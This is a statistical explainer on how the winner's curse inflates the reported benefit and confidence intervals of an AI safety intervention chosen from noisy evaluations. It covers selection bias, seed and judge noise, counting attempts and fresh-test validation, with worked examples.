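# Reporting the benefit of an AI intervention chosen from noisy evaluations

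## Why the best result in a noisy comparison is overstated

AI developers often try several changes to a model, score each one on a set of test prompts, adopt the change with the best score and report that score as the improvement. Each score is partly luck, because a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different number. The change with the highest score therefore tends to have been lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over to later use. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, inflates the reported improvement and makes the usual margin of error around it too optimistic. It occurs even when nobody has made a mistake and each score, taken alone, is right on average.

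### Terms

An intervention is a change to how a developer trains or deploys a model, made to improve its behaviour, such as a fine-tuning recipe (further training on chosen examples), a system prompt (standing instructions) or an output filter. The candidates are the interventions the developer compares, and the winner is the one with the best measured result, which the developer adopts. The benefit of an intervention is the number of percentage points by which it lowers the failure rate compared with the unchanged model, so a drop from 30% to 25% is a benefit of 5 points. The true benefit is the benefit that would be measured on an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. The naive estimate is the winner's measured benefit, reported without correcting for the selection.

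The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance alone. For a failure rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1−p)/n), so using four times as many prompts halves it.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, and its coverage is how often intervals built by the same method contain the true value over repeated use. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because a normally distributed error stays within that distance 95% of the time. Coverage describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Safety arguments often need only a lower bound that the true benefit exceeds with 95% confidence, which is usually set 1.645 standard errors below the estimate.

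Statisticians also have a technical use for the word "honest", which goes back at least to Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*. An honest interval keeps its stated coverage whatever the truth is. Formally, Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, require the lowest coverage over every truth deemed possible to reach the stated level in large samples, and they write that giving this up "appears to contradict the very definition of a confidence set". If the estimate may be biased, the interval has to allow for the bias, as Armstrong and Kolesár's do in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016). When an intervention is chosen because it had the best result, coverage must be counted over repetitions of the whole process, including the choice. Honesty in this sense is not about motive, so a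 candid developer can still publish an interval that lacks it.

### A running example

Suppose a model complies with 30% of the requests it should refuse, and the developer knows this rate precisely from a very large earlier test. The developer tries twenty fine-tuning recipes and scores each on about 430 such requests. The best-scoring recipe complies with 22% of them, or roughly 95. Its measured benefit is 8 percentage points. Because the baseline adds no error, the standard error of this benefit is that of the recipe's score alone, √(0.22 × 0.78 / 430) = 0.020, or 2 points.

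To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every recipe has a standard error of 2 points, although a recipe that failed 30% of the time would have a standard error of 2.2 points. We also assume that the twenty errors are independent, as if each recipe had been tested on its own sample of prompts.

The naive report is then a benefit of 8 points with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 11.9 and a lower bound of 4.7.

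### How much luck the winner carries

If all twenty recipes have the same true benefit, each measured benefit is that value plus an error, and the measurements differ only in their errors. The winner is the recipe with the largest error, so the average overstatement is the average size of the largest of twenty errors.

To find it, we measure errors in standard errors and write Φ(x) for the probability that one normal error falls below x. The largest of K errors falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^K. For x = 1 and K = 20 this is 0.841^20, or about 3%, so the best score among twenty equally good recipes is too high by more than one standard error about 97% of the time. Differentiating Φ(x)^K gives the density of the largest error, Kφ(x)Φ(x)^(K−1), where φ is the normal density. The average largest error is the integral of x times this density, which has no simple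 closed form for general K but is easy to compute numerically. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which brought the effect to the attention of decision analysts, gives the values for up to ten options, including 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table extends the calculation and adds two columns on coverage, which the next part derives.

| Equal candidates | Average overstatement, in standard errors | The same with a standard error of 2 points | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the usual 95% lower bound |
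|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 78% | 60% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points | 60% | 36% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points | 28% | 8% |

A common approximation for the second column, √(2 ln K), is too high at these values of K. For twenty candidates, it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87. Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it holds only when K is large.

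If twenty recipes all had no effect, the winner would still show a measured benefit of 3.7 points on average. Luck alone would produce a winner at 8 points in fewer than one comparison in a hundred, so some of the benefit in the running example is almost certainly real. But twenty recipes with a true benefit of 4.3 points each would also produce a winner at 8 on average, and the winner's score alone is not enough to tell this case from one in which a single recipe is truly worth 8 points. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the noise. Going from twenty recipes to fifty adds less than a point, while quadrupling the prompts per recipe halves the overstatement.

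The direction of the bias does not depend on the candidates having equal true benefits, or on their errors being normal or independent. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof, in which A is the candidate with the highest measured benefit and B is the one with the highest true benefit (they may be the same). A's error, its measured benefit minus its true benefit, is at least A's measured benefit minus B's true benefit, because B's true benefit is at least as large as A's. That difference is at least B's error, because A's measured benefit is at least as large as B's. Which candidate is B does not depend on the scores, so B's error averages zero when the scores are unbiased. A's average error is therefore zero or more.

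Adopting the top scorer may still be sensible even though the estimate of its benefit tends to be too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the candidates' scores are equally noisy and the candidates are otherwise similar, the top scorer is still the best bet.

The curse can also affect a single candidate if the developer's decision to adopt it depends on its score. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change whose true effect is harmful by exactly one standard error, which the developer keeps only if it scores as an improvement. When it does, the measured effect exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2 points, a change that raises the failure rate by 2 points would pass the test 16% of the time, and in those cases it would show an average benefit of about 1 point.

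### What happens to the confidence interval

When all K candidates have the same true benefit, the winner's usual 95% interval contains that benefit exactly when the largest of the K errors lies between −1.96 and +1.96 standard errors. Each error is below +1.96 with probability 0.975, so all K are below it with probability 0.975^K. The exact coverage is lower by 0.025^K, the chance that every error is below −1.96, which is negligible beyond two or three candidates. For K = 20, coverage is about 0.60, so the developer's 95% interval misses the true benefit about 40% of the time, almost always because the true benefit lies below it.

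With two candidates, the two-sided interval still has exactly 95% coverage (0.975² − 0.025²), but nearly all of its misses overstate the benefit, when only half should. A lower bound can miss only by overstating the benefit, so its coverage falls to 0.95^K, which is 90% with two candidates and 36% with twenty. For a safety argument, this coverage, shown in the last column of the table, is the main concern.

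So the usual interval can't be relied on to contain a winner's true benefit at its stated rate. Larger evaluations only partly solve this, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) explain in *Inference on Winners*. For any fixed set of true benefits without an exact tie, the problem eventually disappears as the number of prompts grows, because the best recipe separates from the rest. But at any given number of prompts, some possible true benefits are close enough together to behave like a tie, and the developer doesn't know whether the actual ones are further apart. The problem depends on the gap between the leading candidates relative to the noise. Andrews and colleagues also construct corrected intervals that restore the stated coverage.

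### When the effect shrinks and when it grows

The average overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) call this the null case in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. The winner's error can never be larger than the largest error among all the candidates. It is sure to equal that largest error only when the candidates are equally good, because a candidate that is truly ahead can win without being lucky.

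Smith and Winkler estimated the size of this overstatement for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. This falls to 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart, where the best option wins 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Because of a fault in the simulation, the original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for gaps of one and two, which makes the overstatement seem to shrink much faster than it does. The old table still circulates, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

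In the running example, suppose one recipe truly lowers the failure rate by 8 points and the other nineteen do nothing. The good recipe wins about 97% of the time, and the average overstatement is only about a quarter of a point. Most real comparisons probably fall between this and the full 3.7 points. If the true benefits of the twenty recipes were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, Hu and Tang's formula would give an average overstatement of 2.6 points.

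The overstatement is also smaller when the options share some of their error. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equal options, each as likely to look too good as too bad by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks that one. If the two errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. Developers usually run every recipe on the same prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises all the scores. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where a language model rewrote its own instructions, 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to the individual candidate. If half the variance were specific, the overstatement would fall from 3.7 points to about 2.6. The shared error favours no candidate over another, but it still makes the winner's score uncertain.

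Unequal noise increases the overstatement, because a poorly measured candidate can score further above its true quality by chance. If the twenty recipes are still equally good and the total is still 8,600 prompts, but the developer scores ten recipes on about 750 prompts each and ten on about 110, the standard errors are roughly 1.5 points for the first ten and 4 points for the others. The best score among the poorly measured ten is too high by 1.54 × 4, or 6.2 points, on average, so the overall winner's score is too high by at least that much on average, compared with 3.7 points under the even split. The winner comes from the poorly measured group about 95% of the time. A truly worse recipe can also win because the developer tested it less, so uneven testing harms the choice of recipe as well as the estimate of its benefit.

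### The size of the effect in language-model evaluations

Public leaderboards offer a check on these calculations because they also rank many noisy scores and advertise the top one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were overstated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 competing entries, two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues attributed 0.9 points of that score to selection. This overstatement is much smaller than the one in the running example because the entries share the same tasks and most score far below the leaders. But it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025.

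The overstatement is much larger when the evaluation is small. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a model proposes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were true improvements, so the loop had many chances to keep one that scored well by luck. In the preregistered part of the study, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. These gaps include more than the effect of a single choice among four, because the loops reuse the same items every round, which the derivation above does not cover. In the prompt-tuning simulations in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of overstatement grew with the number of prompts searched.

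### Where the idea comes from

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Smith and Winkler's "optimizer's curse" describes a similar effect without rival bidders. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will find, on average, that it is worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Gelman sees a similar mathematical structure in the two, and language-model researchers now mostly call both the "winner's curse".

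The best-known cautionary case is JOBSTART, a randomised trial that offered education, training and help finding work to young American school dropouts at 13 sites in the late 1980s. The overall results were less positive than its backers had hoped, according to the preface to *JOBSTART* (Cave, Bos and colleagues, 1993). But at one site, the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group across the third and fourth years. CET had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers, and the US Department of Labor paid for an attempt to repeat its success at 12 other sites. *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* (Miller, Bos and colleagues, 2005) followed more than 1,400 young people at those sites and found no effect on employment or earnings.

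It looks like a textbook winner's curse, and Andrews and colleagues showed by simulation that the set-up was likely to produce one. If the programme had had no effect at any of the 13 sites, the best site's estimate would have been too high more than 99.9% of the time, typically by over $2,750, and the usual 95% interval would have contained the true effect less than 75% of the time. The formula above gives 0.975^13, or 72%. When the true effects varied across sites as much as the data suggest, coverage was still below 82%.

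But when they corrected the actual CET estimate for selection, it moved by no more than $3. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that luck played little part in its ranking first, and the whole range of results that the corrected estimate predicted for the new sites was positive. They had to reconstruct the standard errors because the originals no longer exist, but the standard errors would have to be about 1.7 times larger to change the conclusion. Miller and colleagues offer other explanations: only four of the 12 sites reproduced the programme faithfully, the new participants were easier to employ, the economy was stronger, and the control group could find similar training elsewhere. On this evidence, the San Jose figure was about right for San Jose in the 1980s, but it was a mistake to expect the same figure for different people in a different labour market.

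## Deciding what to report and measuring its noise

As the San Jose case suggests, whether an estimate is right can depend on its purpose. The developer has to decide what the winner's 8-point figure should describe before correcting it, because that choice affects both the size of the overstatement and which kinds of noise matter.

### Four things the number could describe

Most readers will take the figure to be the winner's true benefit, since that is what users of the adopted model will get. It could also stand for the true benefit of the best candidate, which may not be the one that won. The gap between these two benefits is the regret, meaning what the developer loses by adopting the wrong recipe. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the three with an identity. If m is the winner's measured benefit, w its true benefit and b the best candidate's true benefit,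 then

(m − w) − (m − b) = b − w

The right-hand side is the regret, which can't be negative, so the naive estimate overstates the winner's benefit by at least as much as it overstates the best candidate's.

In the earlier case, the twenty recipes' true benefits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their mean is 2.75, the winner scores 8.0 points on average but is truly worth 5.4, while the best recipe is worth 6.5. The winner's score therefore overstates its own true benefit by 2.6 points and the best recipe's by 1.5. The 1.1-point difference between the two true benefits is the regret. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that a correction that works well for one of these quantities can do badly for another.

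Regret depends only on which recipe the developer picks, so correcting the reported number doesn't reduce it. With two candidates, the average regret is the gap between their true benefits, Δ, times the chance of picking the worse one, or Δ × Φ(−Δ/s), where s is the standard error of the difference between their scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, s is 2.8 and the average regret never exceeds about half a point. It stays this low because the developer rarely picks the worse recipe when the gap is large and loses little by picking it when the gap is small. A test can therefore be accurate enough for choosing between two recipes but too noisy to measure the benefit of the chosen one.

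Zhang and colleagues add a fourth target, the performance of the whole search. This is the average benefit on fresh prompts if the developer repeatedly drew new prompts, ran the same search on the same budget and adopted whatever came out. In the example above, if each rerun also drew twenty new recipes of the same general quality, this average would be 5.4 points, but a single winner's true benefit would typically differ from it by about 1.6 points. A report on a particular released model should give the winner's own benefit, while a team deciding whether to repeat the search for every new model needs the average over reruns. Zhang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, does not estimate this full average. It starts from a frozen shortlist, so its intervals leave out the chance that a new search would have produced different candidates.

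### One checkpoint or the whole recipe

Running the same fine-tuning recipe twice gives two different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples. Strictly, the winner of the comparison is a checkpoint, the saved state of a model from one training run. The benefit to report is the checkpoint's own if the developer deploys it, and the recipe's average over seeds if the developer publishes the recipe or plans to use it on the next model.

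The winner's curse is worse when estimating the benefit of the recipe than that of the chosen checkpoint. Suppose twenty recipes are equally good on average, each is trained once, and the true failure rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If evaluation noise also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning checkpoint's measured benefit will, on average, be 5.3 points above its recipe's mean benefit. About half of that excess is luck in the evaluation. The other half is real, because the checkpoint is better than its recipe usually produces, but it will probably disappear when someone retrains.

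Chance in training can matter as much as the choice of recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 small models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the dataset's share is 12% to 70%), but a comparison of single checkpoints would often have attributed a difference to the dataset when a seed had caused it.

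### What the 95% refers to

Coverage over repetitions of the whole process can be unconditional or conditional. Unconditional coverage counts every repetition, whichever recipe wins, while conditional coverage counts only the repetitions in which this same recipe wins. A method with 95% conditional coverage for every possible winner also has 95% unconditional coverage, because the overall rate is an average of the rates for the separate winners. But a method with 95% unconditional coverage can have lower conditional coverage for some winners.

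In the earlier case, one recipe is worth 8 points and the other nineteen do nothing. When the good recipe wins, the usual 95% lower bound holds about 95% of the time. A useless recipe wins 3% of comparisons, but it needs a very lucky score to do so, and the bound then holds only about 6% of the time. Because these wins are rare, unconditional coverage is still 92% and hardly reflects the failures.

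Unconditional coverage suits a company or regulator that handles many such reports and wants 95% of them to be right. Conditional coverage suits someone who cares about one named recipe and not about how well the method works when other recipes win. Conditional intervals also tend to be longer, and Berman and colleagues point out that they can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are close. For most release decisions, unconditional coverage is probably enough, because the developer was going to adopt whichever recipe won, and that rule is what has to be reliable.

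A one-sided lower bound is usually enough for a safety report because only an overstated benefit is dangerous. If the safety argument requires a benefit of at least 4.5 points, it still holds if the true benefit is 12. A one-sided bound assigns the whole 5% allowance for error to overstatement. In the naive report this gives 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the lower end of the two-sided interval. Only the one-sided bound clears the threshold, so the developer should commit to one form before seeing the scores.

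### Claiming that the winner is the best

An interval for the winner's benefit does not support the claim "we adopted the best of twenty recipes", which needs its own evidence. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested claims of this kind on data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. When the prompts were resampled, the named winner was actually the best model only 0% to 58% of the time.

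The paper's remedy is to report a set of plausible winners that contains the true best model at least 95% of the time. A model is left out only if another model leads it by more than chance could plausibly explain, given the number of comparisons. The method estimates how large a lead chance can produce by resampling the prompts many times, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together. The resulting sets held 8 to 35 models.

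A cruder version can be calculated by hand. In the running example, the difference between two recipes' scores has a standard error of 2.8 points if their errors are independent. The true best recipe has nineteen rivals, so the 5% allowance for error is split among nineteen comparisons. Each gets 0.26%, which corresponds to 2.79 standard errors, or 7.9 points. Every recipe that scored within 7.9 points of the winner stays in the set, which puts the cut-off at a measured benefit of 0.1. If the recipes ran on the same prompts and shared half their error variance, the margin would shrink to 5.6 points and the cut-off would rise to 2.4. Being in the set isn't evidence that a recipe is good, since a poorly measured recipe can stay in because nobody has shown it to be worse.

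Xu and colleagues found similar uncertainty at the top of SWE-bench Verified. When they resampled the tasks, the two tied leaders each kept first place about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked model took it 26% of the time. Their method put 13 of the 173 entries in the leading group. The resamples contained 268 tasks instead of the full 500, which probably makes the order look somewhat less stable than it is. Rankings also depend on the mix of prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, varied substantially by subject, so anyone who calls a model the best should specify what it is best at.

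The developer can still adopt the top-scoring recipe. They only have to report that it scored best and list the other recipes that might be better.

### Where the noise comes from

A measured failure rate can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The last column of the table refers to the formula √(p(1−p)/n), as applied to independent prompts with one judged answer each.

| Source | What reduces it | Does the usual standard error include it? |
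|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are in the test | More prompts | Yes |
| Random decoding | More prompts, or more answers per prompt | Yes |
| An inconsistent judge | More prompts, or repeated judgements | Yes |
| A biased judge | Checking the judge against people | No |
| The training seed | More training runs | No |

Whether the choice of prompts counts as noise depends on the claim. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for the wider population are longer, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. A safety claim is almost always about requests that nobody has written yet, so it needs the longer interval.

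Decoding noise arises because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and compliance the next time. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a 440-prompt safety test five times on the same models. The scores varied enough between runs that, in their view, a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation. The scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a developer who measures decoding noise only on the original model may underestimate it for the fine-tuned one.

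Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates decoding noise from prompt noise. With N prompts and k answers to each, the squared standard error is

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / k) / N

The variance between prompts is how much the chance of failure differs from prompt to prompt, and the variance within prompts is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. If the two are equal in the running example, ten answers per prompt lower the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.5, and adding more answers per prompt can't lower it below 1.4. A common mistake is to treat the 4,300 answers as 4,300 independent prompts, which would give a standard error of 0.6 points.

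Judges also add noise. Their random errors do limited damage because they average out over the prompts, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. If both rates are the same for every model, a true benefit of 8 points is measured as 6.8. But suppose the true failure rate is 30% and an intervention changes only the style of the responses, so that the judge now catches 70% of failures. The measured failure rate falls from 30.5% to 24.5%, an apparent benefit of 6 points when the true benefit is zero. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those whose failures the judge misses in this way.

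### Computing the standard error

Whenever possible, the developer should run the unchanged model and the candidate on the same prompts and analyse the difference on each prompt. Suppose the unchanged model fails 129 of 430 prompts and the winning candidate fails 95. If 49 prompts are failed only by the unchanged model and 15 only by the winner, the benefit is (49 − 15)/430, or 7.9 percentage points. The differences are +1 for 49 prompts, −1 for 15 and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 64/430 − 0.079², or 0.143. The standard error of the benefit is √(0.143/430), or 1.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of 3.0 points.

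Pairing requires no extra evaluations. Wang finds that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that answer about half the questions correctly must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may be different for refusals.

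Many safety tests reuse the same request in several phrasings or attack templates. Prompts in such a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. To allow for this, the standard error can be calculated from cluster totals, where each total is the sum of the cluster's prompt differences after subtracting the overall average difference from each. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of prompts. If the clusters are of equal size c and two prompts in the same cluster have correlation r, this correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (c − 1)r). For example, if the 430 prompts are really 43 requests in ten phrasings each, with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 2 points to 3.8, as if there were only 116 independent prompts. The naive lower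 bound then falls from 4.7 points to 1.7. With only a handful of clusters, even the corrected standard error tends to be too small.

These intervals also assume that the errors are roughly normal, for which Wang suggests more than about 100 questions. Measuring rare failures takes many more. If a model fails none of 430 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known to be zero. The exact binomial method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.7%, the failure rate at which 430 prompts would produce no failures 5% of the time. With two failures, the normal approximation puts the upper bound at 1.0%, while the exact bound is about 1.5%. Selection makes this problem worse, because the candidate with the fewest failures by luck also gets the smallest estimated standard error. Correcting for selection doesn't necessarily fix it. In Berman and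 colleagues' simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, intervals from two of the leading corrections contained the true value less often than they should have when samples were small.

Official guidance covers part of this. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to consider statistical power when choosing the number of prompts and repeat trials, and to check automated judges against human ones. It is mainly for capability tests and doesn't cover refusal testing or interpreting results, so a safety team has to adapt it.

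### How much training seeds matter

Seed noise is the easiest kind to overlook because adding prompts doesn't reduce it. The training seed affects the model's answers to every prompt, so its effect doesn't average out across them. Measuring it requires training the model again with a different seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured the noise between seeds late in a project on teaching models to reason in Greek, after building several new training sets to improve a disappointing score. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes they had been trying to explain. The usual sampling error for their test was only 3.4 points either way. They estimated the standard deviation between seeds at 4.4 points, but that estimate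 is very imprecise because it comes from three runs, one of which went badly. If seed effects were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 2 to 28 points.

Evidence from safety training supports this too, though the spread between seeds varies widely. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Because this is the largest spread among many cases, it probably overstates what is typical. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals differed by up to 8. Outside safety, *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations between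 seeds of 0.9 to 1.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning on four reasoning and reading tasks.

To make a claim about a recipe after training it only once, the developer has to combine the seed noise with the evaluation noise. In the running example, a seed standard deviation of 1.6 points raises the standard error from 2 to √(2² + 1.6²), or 2.6, and lowers the naive lower bound from 4.7 points to 3.8. With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's seed standard deviation of 4.4 points, the standard error is 4.8 and the lower bound is barely above zero, before any correction for selection.

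Retraining models to measure noise takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a method that takes less. *SHARD* (2026), which introduces a method for making models both safe and helpful, could not retrain every model and instead resampled answers from models already trained. The researchers acknowledged that this measures decoding noise and cannot replace new training runs. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) did train with three seeds, but its code happened to give all three runs the training examples in the same order. The reported spread is therefore only a lower bound on the full seed noise.

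When several runs exist, the analysis should treat each run as one observation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of how models generalise from cheating on tasks, calculated its main error bars by pooling the evaluation scores from all the runs in each condition, and notes that this can understate the variation between runs. When it repeated the comparison with a single score per run, the main differences remained, with a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with four or five runs per condition.

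The number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% significance level requires about 2 × (3.24σ/Δ)² runs per recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4 points, each recipe needs 11 runs to detect a difference of 6.3 points and 40 to detect one of 3.2. They could not do that many runs in either case. A developer in that position can still report on the checkpoint without further training runs, while making no claim about the recipe.

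### Errors that the candidates share

A correction for selection also has to allow for errors that the candidates share. Suppose the developer scores the unchanged model once, on a separate set of 430 prompts, and subtracts each recipe's score from that baseline. The baseline's standard error is 2.2 points and each recipe's is about 2.0, so each benefit has a standard error of 3.0. But any error in the baseline shifts all twenty benefits by the same amount, which gives any two of them a correlation of about 0.55.

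The baseline's error can't change which recipe wins, so the average overstatement for equally good recipes is still 3.7 points. A developer who treated the twenty benefits as independent would calculate 5.6 points and overcorrect. The interval around the winner's benefit still has to use the full 3.0.

Shared prompts have a similar effect, except that the correlation varies between pairs of candidates. Two recipes that differ only in their learning rate may fail on nearly the same prompts, while a recipe and an output filter may share few failures. The developer can estimate these correlations from a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each candidate. Resampling whole rows, as Xu and colleagues do, preserves the correlations without having to model them. This is a good reason to keep the results on individual prompts for every candidate, including those not chosen.

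### Counting the attempts

Most corrections for selection need K, the number of candidates, and developers tend to count too few. An attempt belongs in K if a good enough score would have led the developer to adopt or report it. That includes abandoned recipes, even undisclosed ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of a public ranking based on votes between models' answers, found that one company had tested 27 private variants before publishing a single model. If those variants had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been too high by about 2 standard errors on average.

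Each scored checkpoint also counts as a candidate. *Safety for Whom?* found that safety and needless refusals shifted during training, and it recommends using the measured trade-off to choose when to stop. This is sensible advice for getting a good model, but a developer who follows it by scoring a run after each of twelve passes through the data has twelve candidates from one recipe. Twenty recipes with three scored checkpoints each make 60 candidates. If these were equally good and had independent errors, the average overstatement would rise from 3.7 points to 4.6, and the coverage of the usual lower bound would fall from 36% to 5%. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their error, so the true figures lie between these values.

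Reruns count as extra attempts if the developer keeps the best one. Retraining a recipe with five seeds and reporting the top score adds four attempts, while reporting the average adds none and makes the estimate more precise. Running an evaluation again after a disappointing result and keeping the better score also adds an attempt. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) call picking the luckiest seed the "golden seed" and cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition test from taking the best of 10,000 seeds. They also list choices made after seeing the results, such as the decoding settings, prompt format or scoring software. Each alternative that the developer scored and could have reported is another attempt, so a run that crashed before it was scored doesn't count.

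If the records are incomplete, it is better to guess high for K, because the overstatement grows only slowly with K and a guess that is too high does little harm.

No count is fully adequate when the developer designs each new recipe after studying the last one's failures. The scores then affect which recipes get built as well as which one is chosen, and different prompts would have led to different recipes. A log of the search is still useful. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record every iteration, with what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same record for interventions would supply K. The system that runs the jobs should produce this record, because people forget failed experiments and automated researchers may launch reruns that nobody asked for.

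## Testing the winner on fresh data

A fresh test removes the need to count attempts, even when the developer designed each recipe after studying the last one's failures. The developer picks a winner by any method, runs that one recipe on prompts that played no part in the choice, and reports only the new score.

### Why the bias disappears

Scoring the winner on new prompts gives a new error that had no influence on the choice. That error averages zero whichever recipe won, so the usual confidence interval has its stated coverage again. This is true for each possible winner separately, so the coverage holds conditional on which recipe won as well as unconditionally.

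Suppose the winner in the running example complies with 250 of 1,000 new requests. Its benefit on the fresh test is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.4 and a lower bound of 2.7. Pooling these prompts with the original 430 would give a benefit of 5.9 points, but that figure would be biased upward because the winner was chosen for its results on the original prompts. If the twenty recipes were equally good, the pooled figure would still be 1.1 points too high on average.

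The developer also has to choose the winner before the fresh test. If the developer instead tests three finalists on 333 new prompts each and reports the best score, that score is again selected from noisy results. With three equally good finalists, it would be too high by about 1.9 points on average. A developer who wants a second round of selection needs a third set of prompts for the final figure. The 95% also applies to all fresh tests, including those with results bad enough to stop a release. If developers publish only the tests that clear a threshold, the published benefits will be too high on average, as in Hu and Tang's case of a single candidate.

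Xu and colleagues used the same idea to check leaderboards. They picked the leader on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, rescored it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The average gap between the leader's two scores was 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The overstatement on a full benchmark would be smaller, because scores from more tasks are less noisy. They also point out that private benchmarks have the same problem, because keeping the questions secret stops developers from tuning to them but ranking models on those questions still favours lucky scores.

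### Dividing a fixed budget

Prompts used for a fresh test could instead have helped choose a better recipe. In the running example, testing twenty recipes on 430 prompts each means generating and judging 8,600 answers. The table compares three ways to use those answers in two of the earlier cases. In one, a single recipe has a true benefit of 8 points and the rest have none. In the other, the true benefits have a mean of 2.75 points and a standard deviation of 2, and the best of the twenty is worth 6.5 points on average.

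| Use of the 8,600 answers | Prompts per recipe for choosing | Fresh prompts for the winner | Standard error of the reported benefit | Chance of missing the one good recipe | Winner's average true benefit when recipes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for choosing | 430 | 0 | 2.0 points, plus selection bias | 3% | 5.4 points |
| Half and half | 215 | 215 | 2.8 points | 19% | 4.9 points |
| Screening, then a test of the winner alone | 380 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 5% | 5.3 points |

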